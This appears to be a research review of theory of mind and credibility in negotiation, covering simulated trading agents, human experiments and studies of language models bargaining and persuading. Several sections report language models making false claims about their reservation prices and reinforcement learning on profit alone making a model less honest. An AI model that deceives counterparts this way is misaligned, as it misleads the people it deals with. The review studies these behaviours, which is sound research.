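An order-one agent that responds to an order-zero agent's opening offer prevents the breakdown. Both gained on average at every combination of learning speeds, but the order-zero agent took the larger share, and it did best when it never adjusted. The order-one agent looks for a trade that its partner will accept, so if the partner won't move, it makes the concessions itself and takes a small gain rather than none.

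When the order-one agent moved first, its theory of mind could make the negotiation fail. All these agents assume that their partner learns at the same speed as they do. An order-one agent with a learning speed of 0.4 or less therefore expected a stubborn partner, decided that bargaining wasn't worthwhile, and withdrew before making an offer. Neither side gained anything, although the partner might have been quite flexible.

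Two order-one agents have a milder version of the order-zero problem. Together they gain most when both learn quickly, but the slower learner gets more. Selection would therefore push both towards a learning speed of about 0.2, where their combined gain is smaller.

The order-two agent had a clear advantage over its order-one partner, usually gaining more regardless of who made the first offer or how fast either learned. Its model of the partner is accurate only when their learning speeds match, yet it did no better in those cases than in others, so it was enough to model the partner roughly, as an agent that interprets offers.

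Against an order-zero partner, order-two agents did no better than order-one agents. An order-zero agent does not infer anyone's goal from an offer, so an offer cannot be designed to inform or mislead it. Two order-two agents split their gains fairly evenly, and the learning speed that was best for each agent's gain was also best for their combined gain. But their best combined gain was lower than that of the best order-zero pairs, partly because they used rounds to make offers that they expected the other to refuse.

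These results suggest that agents do not strictly need to model what a partner believes of them, because agents that store only acceptance rates can trade well. They also suggest that modelling a partner's beliefs about one's goal helps when the partner is forming such beliefs and acting on them.

### People at the same table

In *Savvy software agents can encourage the use of second-order theory of mind* (2015), De Weerd, Broers and Verbrugge had 27 students at the University of Groningen negotiate with these agents. Each student played eight games against an agent of each order. The students knew that their partner was a computer and that they would face different "clients", but not that the clients differed in theory of mind. A game ended after six refused offers, and the agents kept no information about the student from one game to the next.

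The students outscored order-zero agents by 60 points and trailed order-one agents by 50, on a smaller points scale than the simulations used. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of order-two agents. Agreements with order-two agents tended to waste the least, although in every block of games both sides could have done better.

To estimate how the students were reasoning, the experimenters used an order-three agent to classify the students' offers by the order of reasoning they resembled. The offers looked more like second-order reasoning when the partner was an order-two agent, and the change took only a few games. Earlier studies of strategic games had generally found people slow to make such adjustments.

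The measure sorts offers by resemblance, so a student who copied the style of an order-two partner's offers could have looked like an order-two reasoner without thinking about anyone's beliefs. The students also did not behave quite like any of the simulated agents. In the simulations, order-one agents did worse than both order-zero and order-two partners, but they did better than the people they played against.

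### When the board keeps changing

In a later study, *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) used a three-player version of the game to examine when theory of mind is worth the effort. Two players each make one offer to the third, the responder, who accepts whichever is better for her or refuses both. All players can see each other's goals, so each bidder's uncertainty is about what the rival will offer.

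In one example, an order-one bidder expects its rival to make an offer worth 55 points to the responder half of the time, and an offer she will refuse the other half. If the bidder also offers her 55, it would gain 75 if it won, but it has a one in four chance of losing to the rival, so its expected gain is 56.25. If it offers her 60, it is sure to win and gains 70. It therefore offers 60, giving up five points to secure the trade.

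De Weerd and colleagues scored each bidder after 1,000 practice games and averaged the results over 5,000 runs. When the board, chips and goals never changed, an order-zero bidder gained 14.8 points against an order-zero rival, and an order-one bidder gained 16.8. When all three changed every game, the order-zero bidder gained nothing and the order-one bidder gained 22.0. Second- and third-order theory of mind added smaller gains, and fourth-order added none. On the fixed board, going beyond order one helped only if the rival also used theory of mind.

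Order-zero agents collapsed largely because of how they learn. In the earlier two-player game, they coped with new boards because they grouped past offers by the number of chips that changed hands. In the three-player game, they kept a separate acceptance rate for every exact combination of board, chips and responder's goal. With about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible boards, they practically never met the same situation twice, so they kept assuming that the responder would accept anything and asked for all her chips. The 22-point gap therefore compares theory of mind with having no usable experience, and it would probably have been smaller if order-zero agents had generalised even crudely from past offers.

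The general point still holds despite this objection. An order-one bidder can work out what a responder would accept on a board it has never seen, because it models her goal. A tactic based on past acceptances depends on some resemblance between the new board and earlier ones. This fits the claim that tactics stop working when conditions change, though it supports modelling a partner's goals more than modelling how one appears to that partner.

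When both bidders used more theory of mind, the responder gained more and the bidders gained slightly less. On the fixed board, two order-zero bidders gained an average of 15.0 points each and the responder gained 21.4. Two order-two bidders gained 14.4 each and the responder gained 28.1, because the bidders used their better predictions to outbid each other.

Research on language models also suggests that the right amount of such reasoning depends on the partner. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* found that language-model agents coordinated worse when their orders of theory of mind were mismatched, because some reasoned too little about their partner and others too much. An agent coordinated better when it estimated its partner's order from earlier interactions and adjusted its own to fit. The tasks, which included a matrix game, grid navigation and the cooking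 game Overcooked, were cooperative, so the finding may not carry over to bargaining. Order-two traders did well in bargaining against order-one partners despite the mismatch.

### Beliefs about goals, knowledge and honesty

An order-two trader models what its partner believes about the trader's goal, but not whether the partner thinks the trader is honest. Its equations have no counterpart to q, the seller's estimate of how likely the buyer is to believe her. The closest quantity is the trader's confidence that its partner is an order-one reasoner. This is confidence that the partner pays attention to what offers reveal, and a partner can pay attention to a message without believing it.

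The traders have little need for more than this in the game. They make only offers, not claims, so they cannot say anything false. An offer can still create a false impression, but it commits the trader to the trade if the partner accepts, which makes it easier to trust than the seller's story about a rival. The traders carry a record of which offers partners have accepted from one game to the next, but nothing like a persistent self-image.

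An experiment in *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) comes closer to credibility, though it involves no bargaining. People taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. The learner estimated what its teacher thought it knew. When it detected a gap between this estimate and its actual knowledge, it told the teacher what it thought it was being taught and which alternative it had not yet ruled out. Two comparison learners, which did not model the teacher's beliefs, could also make two statements at a time, but only about how sure they were of the rule.

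Callaghan and colleagues analysed 30 teachers, each of whom taught all three learners. After feedback containing two statements, teachers chose more informative cards for the second-order learner than for the other two. They rated its feedback more useful (3.62, compared with 3.14 for each of the others), but were no more confident that it was learning or that they understood what it knew. The other learners never made the same kind of statement, so some of the benefit may have come from the wording and not from the model used to decide when to use it.

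This learner estimates what a particular person thinks it knows. Knowledge is part of competence, so this is a partial estimate of its credibility, which it uses to correct a false impression. However, the learner has no reason to lie, and its teacher has no reason to suspect it of lying.

Honesty becomes an issue in Coloured Trails once players can make promises. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) adapts the game for language models on a 4 by 4 board. In one version, a player can promise to supply chips for some of its partner's later moves if the partner does the same. The promise isn't binding, and when the time comes the player may refuse or may have run out of the right chips. A partner deciding whether to rely on the promise therefore has to judge both the player's intentions and its competence. The simulated traders never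 had to do this because their trades took effect at once.

Wyse and colleagues gave the models enforceable contracts, but did not test whether the models estimated how far their partners trusted them. Under one type of contract, the game transfers the promised chip automatically, and a player that can't supply it scores zero. Contracts that the models negotiated themselves could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. When promises are enforced this way, a player has less need for its partner's trust, and so less need to estimate it.

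## Language models bargaining over hidden prices

Hagglers can lie about their limits. When a seller says she can't go any lower, the buyer can judge that claim only by her words and offers. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain under these conditions and measured who got the better price, how honest the agents were and how readily they believed each other.

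The agents bargained over cheap items such as a kilogram of white rice. For the rice, the seller's reservation price was drawn at random from between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's from between $2.10 and $3.00, so a deal was always worth making. The gap between these prices is the surplus, which the sale price divides between the two sides. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent an offer and a free-form message at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's ask, they traded at the midpoint. If six rounds passed without a deal, neither gained anything.

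Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested four information conditions: both agents knew both reservation prices, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other's reservation price knew the range it came from. They ran 80 negotiations per condition with each of five models, and each model played both sides.

The prompt also described the counterpart's beliefs to an informed agent. For example, an informed rice seller read that the buyer thought the seller's reservation price was equally likely to be anywhere from $1.20 to $2.10. The prompt thus supplied the second-order belief that a seller would exploit by lying about its costs. But this belief covers only what the buyer thinks before anyone has spoken, so it isn't an estimate of the seller's credibility, which is how far the buyer will believe what the seller says.

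Standard bargaining models predict that the informed side will take most of the surplus, either by making take-it-or-leave-it offers or by waiting for the other side to give in. Those models use slightly different rules from this game, but the results went so far the other way that the difference in rules seems unlikely to be the whole explanation:

| Model | Buyer's share of the surplus when only the seller knows both prices | Seller's share when only the buyer knows both prices |
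|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

The uninformed side did better with every model and in both roles. When both sides knew both prices, the split was close to even. Nearly all negotiations in every condition ended in a deal.

The informed agents tried to mislead. GPT-5.2, which could see both reservation prices, scored the transcripts for honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies about one's reservation price, 1 means misleading claims that are technically true, and 2 means keeping quiet about anything unhelpful. Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. In a negotiation over a loaf of bread where neither side knew the other's price, Claude Opus 4.7 told the buyer "I can't go below $2.30" when its reservation price was $1.32. On a similar scale for credulity,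 where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them, uninformed agents averaged between 2.3 and 2.7.

These scores are rough. A second judge, GLM 5.2, agreed that informed agents were misleading, but scored the uninformed buyers of three models slightly below 2 for credulity. One of the researchers also rated 20 transcripts by hand and matched GPT-5.2's score only 27% of the time. The prices, which don't depend on any judge, show that the misleading agents got the worse deals.

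### Ignorance as a commitment

The offers explain most of this. Uninformed buyers opened below the seller's true reservation price in 66% of negotiations, and uninformed sellers opened above the buyer's in 71%. When both sides knew both prices, agents made such opening offers only 5 to 7% of the time.

Suppose the rice seller's reservation price is $1.60 and the buyer's is $2.60, so that the surplus is exactly $1. The average offers of the five models then translate into these prices:

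| Who knows both prices | Buyer's first bid | Seller's first ask | Buyer's last bid | Seller's last ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $1.72 | $2.48 | $2.08 | $2.05 |
| Only the seller | $1.31 | $2.42 | $1.96 | $1.92 |
| Only the buyer | $1.80 | $3.06 | $2.29 | $2.23 |

A buyer who knows that the seller can't accept less than $1.60 rarely bids below that, but one who knows only the range starts at $1.31. The uninformed buyer raises its bid by more than an informed one would, but it starts so low that it still finishes 12 cents better off. The informed seller starts slightly lower than it would if both sides knew both prices, and finishes 13 cents lower.

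Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this to the economist Thomas Schelling's point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that weakness in bargaining is often strength. If a buyer has visibly bound herself to pay no more than $1.90, the seller must choose between $1.90 and no sale. Ignorance has a similar effect, because an agent that doesn't know its demand is impossible can keep making it.

The comparison is not exact, because a commitment works only when the other side can see that the bargainer is unable to move, and the uninformed agents could move and did. An informed seller could have held out at $2.50, knowing that the buyer would gain from accepting. The uninformed buyer therefore benefited as if it had committed itself, but only because the seller didn't test it. The buyer had no need to estimate whether it seemed tough. It opened near the favourable end of the range in its prompt,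 which is a learned tactic or close to one.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also suggest that informed agents settle early because they know that a mutually beneficial deal exists. But uninformed agents can work that out too, since every price in the seller's range is below the buyer's reservation price. Only the informed agent knows which price would split the gains evenly. The experiment doesn't test this, but the informed agent may treat that price as the reasonable outcome and move towards it, while its counterpart has no such target.

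Each model also played only against itself, so a habit that two copies share could look like a general fact about bargaining. The reversal did not appear in Qwen3-8B, an older and weaker model, so it may depend on a model's abilities or on how the researchers set the price ranges.

### Bargaining without messages

To measure how much the messages mattered, Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed them, so the agents saw only each other's offers. With GPT-5.2, an uninformed buyer facing an informed seller beat an even split by 17.8% of the surplus with messages and by 9.5% without them. For an uninformed seller facing an informed buyer, the advantage fell from 7.3% to 5.6%, which is not a statistically significant change. The uninformed side kept more than half of its advantage in both cases, so the offers account for most of the effect.

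Talking seems to have hurt the informed seller, which took about 32% of the surplus when both sides could talk and about 40% when neither could. Because the ablation silenced both agents at once, we can't tell whether the seller's messages hurt the seller or the buyer's messages helped the buyer. Either way, the seller's misleading claims did not make up for its weak offers.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Rationalis?* that words made even less difference in a simulated house sale. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Four small OpenAI models bargained either in free text or by exchanging only numbers, and each model's median price differed by $500 or less between the two formats. Pairs of people settled at $230,000 in both formats, so the small effect of words isn't unique to language models.

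The necessity argument's first premise is that an agent's payoff depends on what the counterpart believes about it, and this held only weakly in these negotiations. A seller that knew exactly how much the buyer believed its claims about its costs would still have lost money by dropping its price too soon. This kind of price bargaining is therefore a poor test of whether estimating credibility helps, at least until the agents make better offers.

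### Rewarding profit alone

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high reward. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, and had no term for honesty or deception. In some runs they trained only the buyer and in others only the seller, each against a copy of the model without this training. They used the training algorithms GRPO and CISPO.

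In the condition they had trained in, where only they knew both prices, trained buyers moved the price in their own favour by about 45% of the surplus. Trained sellers moved it by 35% with GRPO and 47% with CISPO. Honesty scores fell by about 0.35 points for buyers, 0.44 for GRPO sellers and 0.72 for CISPO sellers. The CISPO seller was so aggressive that the untrained buyer paid slightly more than its reservation price on average. This seller's deal rate was also 28 percentage points lower than an untrained seller's.

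The drop in honesty scores may partly reflect the sellers' asking prices. Miceli-Barone and colleagues show the opening messages of an untrained seller and of one trained by CISPO in self-play, where one model learned both roles. They are selling the same bag of salt, for which the buyer will pay at most $6.17. Both make bland remarks about finding a fair price, but the untrained seller asks for $5.50 and the trained one for $7.00. GPT-5.2 gave the untrained seller 2 for honesty and the trained one 0. The trained seller might have lied in the next round, but GPT-5.2 could also be treating an inflated price as a false claim about costs.

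Removing the messages affected buyers and sellers differently. The CISPO buyer's share of the surplus in its training condition fell from 72% to 51%. The CISPO seller's price hardly changed, but the share of its negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 76% to 30% in its training condition, and from 63% to 2.5% against a buyer that knew both prices. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that trained buyers exploit the messages, while trained sellers rely on aggressive offers.

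The trained buyers' gains did not depend entirely on messages. An untrained buyer took only about 29% of the surplus without messages, so the CISPO buyer kept a good part of its improvement when it couldn't talk. The GRPO buyer took 65% in its training condition with or without messages.

When both sides knew both prices, both trained buyers did depend on messages, taking 72% and 74% of the surplus with them and 54% and 57% without. The seller's prompt contained the buyer's true reservation price, so a lie about it should not have worked, and the messages must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making a low bid seem friendly or final. They may have done the same for the CISPO seller, whose high prices mostly led to no sale unless polite messages came with them. If so, the messages affected how the counterpart judged the agent's intentions, which is part of credibility, but had little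 to do with whether the counterpart believed a particular claim.

### A tactic or a hidden estimate

A trained seller might have learned only that high prices and vague, pleasant messages earn more. Or it might have learned to estimate how much the buyer believes it and to push harder when the buyer seems trusting. Either habit would raise profits and lower honesty scores.

The way Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained the agents favours the simpler explanation. When they trained only the buyer or only the seller, that agent always faced the same opponent, an untrained Qwen3-8B that responded with very little randomness. The items and prices varied, but the opponent's credulity can't have varied much. An agent gains little by estimating a quantity that hardly changes, and a tactic tuned to that one opponent could have earned nearly all of the available reward.

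The self-play runs suggest the same thing. When neither side knew the other's price, the model became less honest as a seller, by 0.24 points with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO, but about 0.15 points more credulous as a buyer. If it had learned, in general, when sellers are believable, its experience as a dishonest seller should have made it a warier buyer. This evidence is weak because the two judges agreed less about credulity than about honesty.

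However, Qwen3-8B's earlier training data included a great deal of text about liars and their victims. The model may have learned from it to estimate whether people believe a speaker, and the reward could then have taught it to use that estimate. Prices and honesty scores can't rule this out, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues did not examine the model's internal states.

Researchers can look for an agent's estimate of its own credibility with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some quantity from a model's internal activity. They would need to test the agent with buyers who respond alike but differ in whether they believe the seller, because otherwise the probe might detect only how likely the buyer is to accept the next offer. For example, one scripted buyer could believe the seller's story about costs but have little money, while another disbelieves the story but is in a hurry. If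 each accepts the next offer half the time, a selling agent that tracks only acceptance has no reason to represent them differently, but one that estimates its credibility should show a higher value for the first buyer.

The probe could still be responding to phrases such as "I don't believe you". To test for this, the experimenters could train it on buyers who state their doubts and test it on buyers who show them in other ways, such as by asking for a receipt. They would also have to check that it tracks belief in the seller rather than general suspicion. The reading should stay high when a buyer trusts the seller but doubts a price-comparison website that the seller mentions.

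Even an accurate reading would show only that the information is there, not that the agent uses it. To test whether it does, the experimenters could change the agent's internal activity mid-negotiation to represent a sceptical buyer, without changing the conversation. If the agent uses a credibility estimate, it should stop making unsupported claims and offer proof or a lower price instead. Its other judgements, such as how much money the buyer has, should stay the same. Erasing the estimate should reduce profits mainly when buyers differ in how trusting they are.

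A null result from the probe would be harder to interpret, since the model might store the estimate in a form that a simple classifier can't read. But if changing or erasing every candidate representation of the estimate didn't affect the agent's bluffing, that would be strong evidence that the bluffing is a learned tactic.

### Having a belief and using it

A negotiator can have accurate information about its partner and still get little from it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce study, examined this with a simulated car purchase. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms, including price, car model, delivery date and warranty. Each had random, private preferences. The experimenters gave a ranked summary of the other side's preferences to neither agent, one or both, and ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement. The main experiments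 used Qwen3-235B, a large open model.

Besides supplying the information, the prompts instructed informed agents to use the partner's most important terms as leverage, demand something in return for each concession, and leave the partner just enough to accept.

Informing the seller helped the buyer. On a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal deal, the buyer's average result rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The share of negotiations that failed also rose, from 13% to 22%. Informing only the buyer made almost no difference. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller again raised the buyer's result by 0.07 and did not help the seller.

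The agents had taken in the information. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract beliefs about the partner from the agents' written reasoning. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of the beliefs informed buyers had expressed were correct, meaning they named one of the seller's five most important terms and the direction the seller preferred. These buyers had the list in their prompts, so this mostly shows that they kept it in mind. But uninformed agents, who had only the conversation to go on, also did better than chance.

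In 2024, models seemed to have trouble at an earlier stage. *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) had them read conversations in which people bargained over food, water and firewood for a camping trip. The models were consistently worse than humans at identifying what the speakers wanted, believed and intended. The two studies' tasks differ too much to measure progress between them, but the main problem in the car negotiations was no longer a failure to notice what the partner wanted.

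The difficulty was in making the offers. Sellers tended to move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, but got little or nothing in return. When only one side was informed, that side usually got the least in return for its concessions. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior didn't get a higher price for it, and prices differed by less than $1,000 on average. In negotiations over sedans, the first price mentioned predicted the final price much better than how much either side cared about price.

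Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix this by making both agents complete a form before every offer, naming something to give, something to ask for in return, and a package combining the two. The form did not make the deals more efficient, and among informed agents it raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20%. In one case, each agent proposed a sensible trade, but the seller's undid the buyer's. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller's next package added accessories but put the allowance back to $5,000.

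The instructions may have caused some of the accommodation. Besides advice about leverage, the prompts included instructions to treat making a deal as important and to seriously consider reasonable offers. But sellers and buyers had the same instructions, so the instructions don't explain why Qwen3-235B gave way more as a seller than as a buyer.

This experiment tested beliefs about the partner's preferences. It didn't test whether an agent knew how honest or competent it seemed, so it can't show that language models fail to use estimates of their own credibility. It does show that putting a belief into an agent's prompt, and even into its reasoning, doesn't guarantee that the belief will improve its choices. Informed agents in the rice negotiations had the same trouble using a counterpart's reservation price. An agent might also fail to use a second-order belief, so an experimenter who added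 one and saw no improvement would not know whether the belief was unhelpful or the agent hadn't used it.

A language model can write down a correct belief in one sentence and fail to use it in the next. The traders that de Weerd and colleagues built don't have this problem, because their equations feed any change in a belief directly into the choice of offer.

### Against business students

Language models can outbargain people even when they use information poorly. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 negotiate with students at the end of a negotiation course at an elite American business school. In the simpler exercise, GPT-5 tried to buy a property from a student, and they bargained only over the price. Across 68 completed deals, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus.

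A second exercise covered seven terms of a job offer, and the students had just received coaching on that kind of negotiation. They took 53.8% of the surplus over 40 deals, but the difference between their share and GPT-5's wasn't statistically significant.

In the job negotiations and half of the property negotiations, GPT-5 had a scaffold, software that prompts a model to take extra steps before it replies. In one step, the model privately recorded the offers so far, the opponent's pattern of concessions, and what the opponent seemed to value and be unable to accept. In the next, it planned its message. The record had no place for what the opponent thought of the model. The planning instructions included giving reasons when this "strengthens credibility", but the scaffold did not check whether the opponent found those reasons credible.

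GPT-5 took 58% of the surplus in the property exercise without the scaffold and 62% with it, which isn't a significant difference. The scaffold helped weaker models more. Zhu and colleagues had two copies of the same model negotiate a job offer and measured what share of the maximum joint gain they achieved. Pairs of students averaged 87%.

| Model | Joint gain without the scaffold | Joint gain with the scaffold |
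|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 95% |
| Grok 3 | 85% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 86% |

The gains for the last three models are statistically significant. A planning form didn't help in the car negotiations, but that form asked only for a trade, while this scaffold also kept a running record of the negotiation. Zhu and colleagues always added the record and the plan together, so their results don't separate the benefit of modelling the opponent from the benefit of keeping track of the offers.

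A model that cooperates well with a copy of itself also won't necessarily win against other models. When different models played one another, Grok 3 Mini's average share of the surplus rose from 45% when none had the scaffold to 51% when all did, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 54% to 50% and GPT-4.1's from 48% to 43%. The shares in a deal must add up to 100%, so a model could improve and still get a smaller share if its opponents improved more.

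These matches between different models also give some evidence on whether lying helps a negotiator. The rice negotiations could not, because a model that plays only against itself always averages about half of the surplus. Zhu and colleagues had a language model count lies by comparing each negotiator's statements with its private instructions. In 3,270 deals over several issues, telling one more lie per ten messages than the opponent was associated with getting about 0.3 percentage points more of the surplus. This correlation is small and may reflect other things that aggressive negotiators do. Several models lied more often when only the price was at stake, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of checking claims in such negotiations.

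Zhu and colleagues also measured what they call reputation. To judge whether each negotiator would be good to do business with again, another language model read the transcripts and scored integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct. Without the scaffold, the models' averages ranged from 0.56 to 0.64 out of 1, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 the highest. In the same 3,270 deals, a reputation score 0.1 higher than the opponent's was associated with getting about 2.3 percentage points less of the surplus.

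The scoring instructions reward generosity as well as honesty, so a negotiator that gives more away is likely to score higher and earn less. Each negotiation was also a single encounter, so a poor reputation could not hurt later deals. The results therefore do not show that being believed reduces earnings.

More importantly, the scores came from an observer with nothing at stake, so they may not reflect how much the counterpart trusted the agent. To measure credibility, the experimenters would have to ask the counterpart during the negotiation which of the agent's claims it believed, and then ask the agent to predict the answers.

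## Claims that can be checked: insurance, hiring and used-car sales

A buyer can check what a used-car seller says about the car's service history by asking for the paperwork, but has nothing to check when a haggler says she can't go any lower. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had language models play MixTalk, a game in which the receiver of a message can check some of its claims but not others.

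### How MixTalk works

The game has three versions. A seller describes a car to a buyer, a job applicant writes to a recruiter, or a patient submits a claim to an insurer. Only the wording differs, and each game has four steps:

1. The sender sees the true values of 12 or 24 attributes, each a whole number from 0 to 4. The receiver has a way to check half of them, such as how complete the service record is, but not the other half, such as how comfortable the ride is.
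2. The sender chooses which attributes to mention and what value to claim for each. It pays for every claim, true or false, which represents the effort of putting a case together. It also writes a short statement in the voice of the seller, applicant or patient.
3. The receiver reads the message and can pay for a limited number of checks. Some are exact, while others are noisy or sometimes unavailable.
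4. The receiver estimates every attribute, including those that the sender left out.

Both sides know the rules, including what each of them wants, which attributes tend to go together and what every check costs. Their payoffs are:

sender: U_S = g(θ̂, θ) − γ × (cost of claims)

receiver: U_R = −ℓ(θ, θ̂) − λ × (cost of checks)

Here θ is the true values and θ̂ is the receiver's estimates of them. The sender's persuasion score, g, rewards accurate estimates of some attributes and high estimates of others. The receiver's error is ℓ, and γ and λ are the weights on the costs. If an exact check contradicts any claim, g and ℓ both become zero, but the cost of the sender's claims still counts against it. A receiver that catches one lie therefore gets a perfect accuracy score.

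### When silence looks bad

The game builds on the economics of disclosure. Suppose equal numbers of cars are in each of five conditions, from 0 (worst) to 4 (best). Every seller can prove her car's condition for free, and buyers pay according to the condition they expect. If buyers took silence to mean an average car, a 2, the sellers of 3s and 4s would gain by showing proof. The remaining cars would then average 1, so the sellers of 2s would show proof too, followed by the sellers of 1s. Only the sellers of 0s have nothing to gain. Economists call this process unraveling.

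A seller deciding whether to stay silent has to predict what the buyer will infer from her silence. But once buyers assume the worst about a silent seller, she no longer needs to make that prediction, because showing proof never earns her less than saying nothing. A program that always disclosed would then do as well as one that modelled the buyer.

Real buyers are often less suspicious. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, unless they had repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. The senders therefore seem to have predicted what receivers would do, but they did not necessarily predict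 how honest they themselves seemed.

Unraveling also weakens when the buyer can't tell why the seller is silent. A missing service record might mean neglect, or a previous owner might have lost it. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) combines such obstacles into a single random cost that only the sender knows, and shows that uncertainty about it can lead senders to disclose unfavourable news. A seller may then need to anticipate what the buyer will think of her reasons for staying silent, which is a second-order belief about her own intentions.

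A seller can also mislead without saying anything false, by choosing what to disclose. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman who chose a chart, perhaps an accurate one, showing that one model costs less to buy and run over its lifetime.

### Senders who bind themselves in advance

Another part of the theory, Bayesian persuasion, concerns senders who commit to a disclosure rule before they know the facts. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run and must by law report the result in full.

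A perfect investigation would lead the judge to convict only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Three-sevenths of the 70% who are innocent is 30% of all defendants, so the investigation points to guilt in 60% of cases, and is right in half of them. That is just enough for the judge to convict in all of those cases, even though she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions.

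The prosecutor has to anticipate what the judge will believe about the defendant after each possible result of the investigation. Her opinion of the prosecutor doesn't matter, because he can't alter or hide the result.

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, examine what happens when the commitment might fail. In their example, a head of state who wants a firm to invest commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The bank reports independently with probability c, and otherwise releases whatever message the head of state wants. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm makes a large investment only if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good.

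Suppose the leader commissions a fully accurate report but would always send good news if she could interfere. When the news is good, the economy is good with probability 1/(2 − c), which is 75% when c is 2/3. The firm then invests 4/3 on average, on a scale where a small investment is 1 and a large one is 2. If c is lower than 2/3, the firm won't make a large investment even if she commissions a fully accurate report, and the average drops to 1. The leader therefore has to know how credible the report will be, but c describes the bank's independence, and the model assumes everyone knows it.

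In MixTalk, the sender is not bound in advance and chooses its claims after seeing the facts. Its checkable claims are credible partly because of the checks and the penalty, but its other claims are close to cheap talk.

### Fabricating, exaggerating and omitting

Mahmud and colleagues call false claims about checkable attributes "fabrication" and false claims about uncheckable ones "exaggeration". A simplified car sale shows when each is profitable.

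A seller's car deserves a 1 for both its service record and its reliability, but the buyer can check only the record. Her persuasion score is the average of his two estimates, divided by 4. She can make one claim, for a penalty of 0.05. The buyer assumes that the record is a 1 if she doesn't mention it, and that reliability is a 2 unless she convinces him otherwise.

If she says nothing, she scores (1 + 2)/8 = 0.375. If she claims a perfect service record, the buyer accepts the claim unless he checks it, which he does with probability p. She then expects

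0.75(1 − p) − 0.05

If she claims perfect reliability, he believes her with probability q, and she expects

0.325 + 0.25q

Her best choice depends on both probabilities:

| Chance of a check (p) | Trusting buyer (q = 0.6) | Wary buyer (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Fabricate (0.625) | Fabricate (0.625) |
| 40% | Exaggerate (0.475) | Fabricate (0.400) |
| 60% | Exaggerate (0.475) | Say nothing (0.375) |

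If the buyer is trusting, the seller should switch from fabricating to exaggerating when p passes 30%. If the buyer is wary, she should switch from fabricating to saying nothing when p reaches about 43%.

A sender can roughly estimate p from the rules of MixTalk. The smaller games have six checkable attributes and allow two to four checks, so a receiver that used all its checks at random would examine each attribute between a third and two thirds of the time. But a sensible receiver checks the claims it doubts, so p also depends on what the receiver believes. The rules are even less useful for estimating q. The receiver can learn from them which attributes the sender wants to inflate, but not how much to discount each claim.

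### The tournament

Mahmud and colleagues tested five models from 2025 in 30 settings: five sets of rules for each of the two sizes, each in all three versions. Every model played both roles against every model, with 90 games per pairing at each size. The average scores were:

| Model | As sender | As receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.50 | 0.56 |
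| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill as a sender and skill as a receiver are "largely inverse". This pattern fits Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT-5-mini did well in both roles and GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both. Five models are too few to establish a general trade-off.

The receiver scores also depend less on resisting persuasion than they seem to. The ranking mostly reflects how little the models spent on checks to reach similar answers. In the smaller games, their accuracy ranged only from 0.83 to 0.86, while their spending on checks ranged from 0.28 to 1.03. GPT-4.1-mini estimated the attributes as accurately as GPT-5-mini but spent nearly four times as much on checks.

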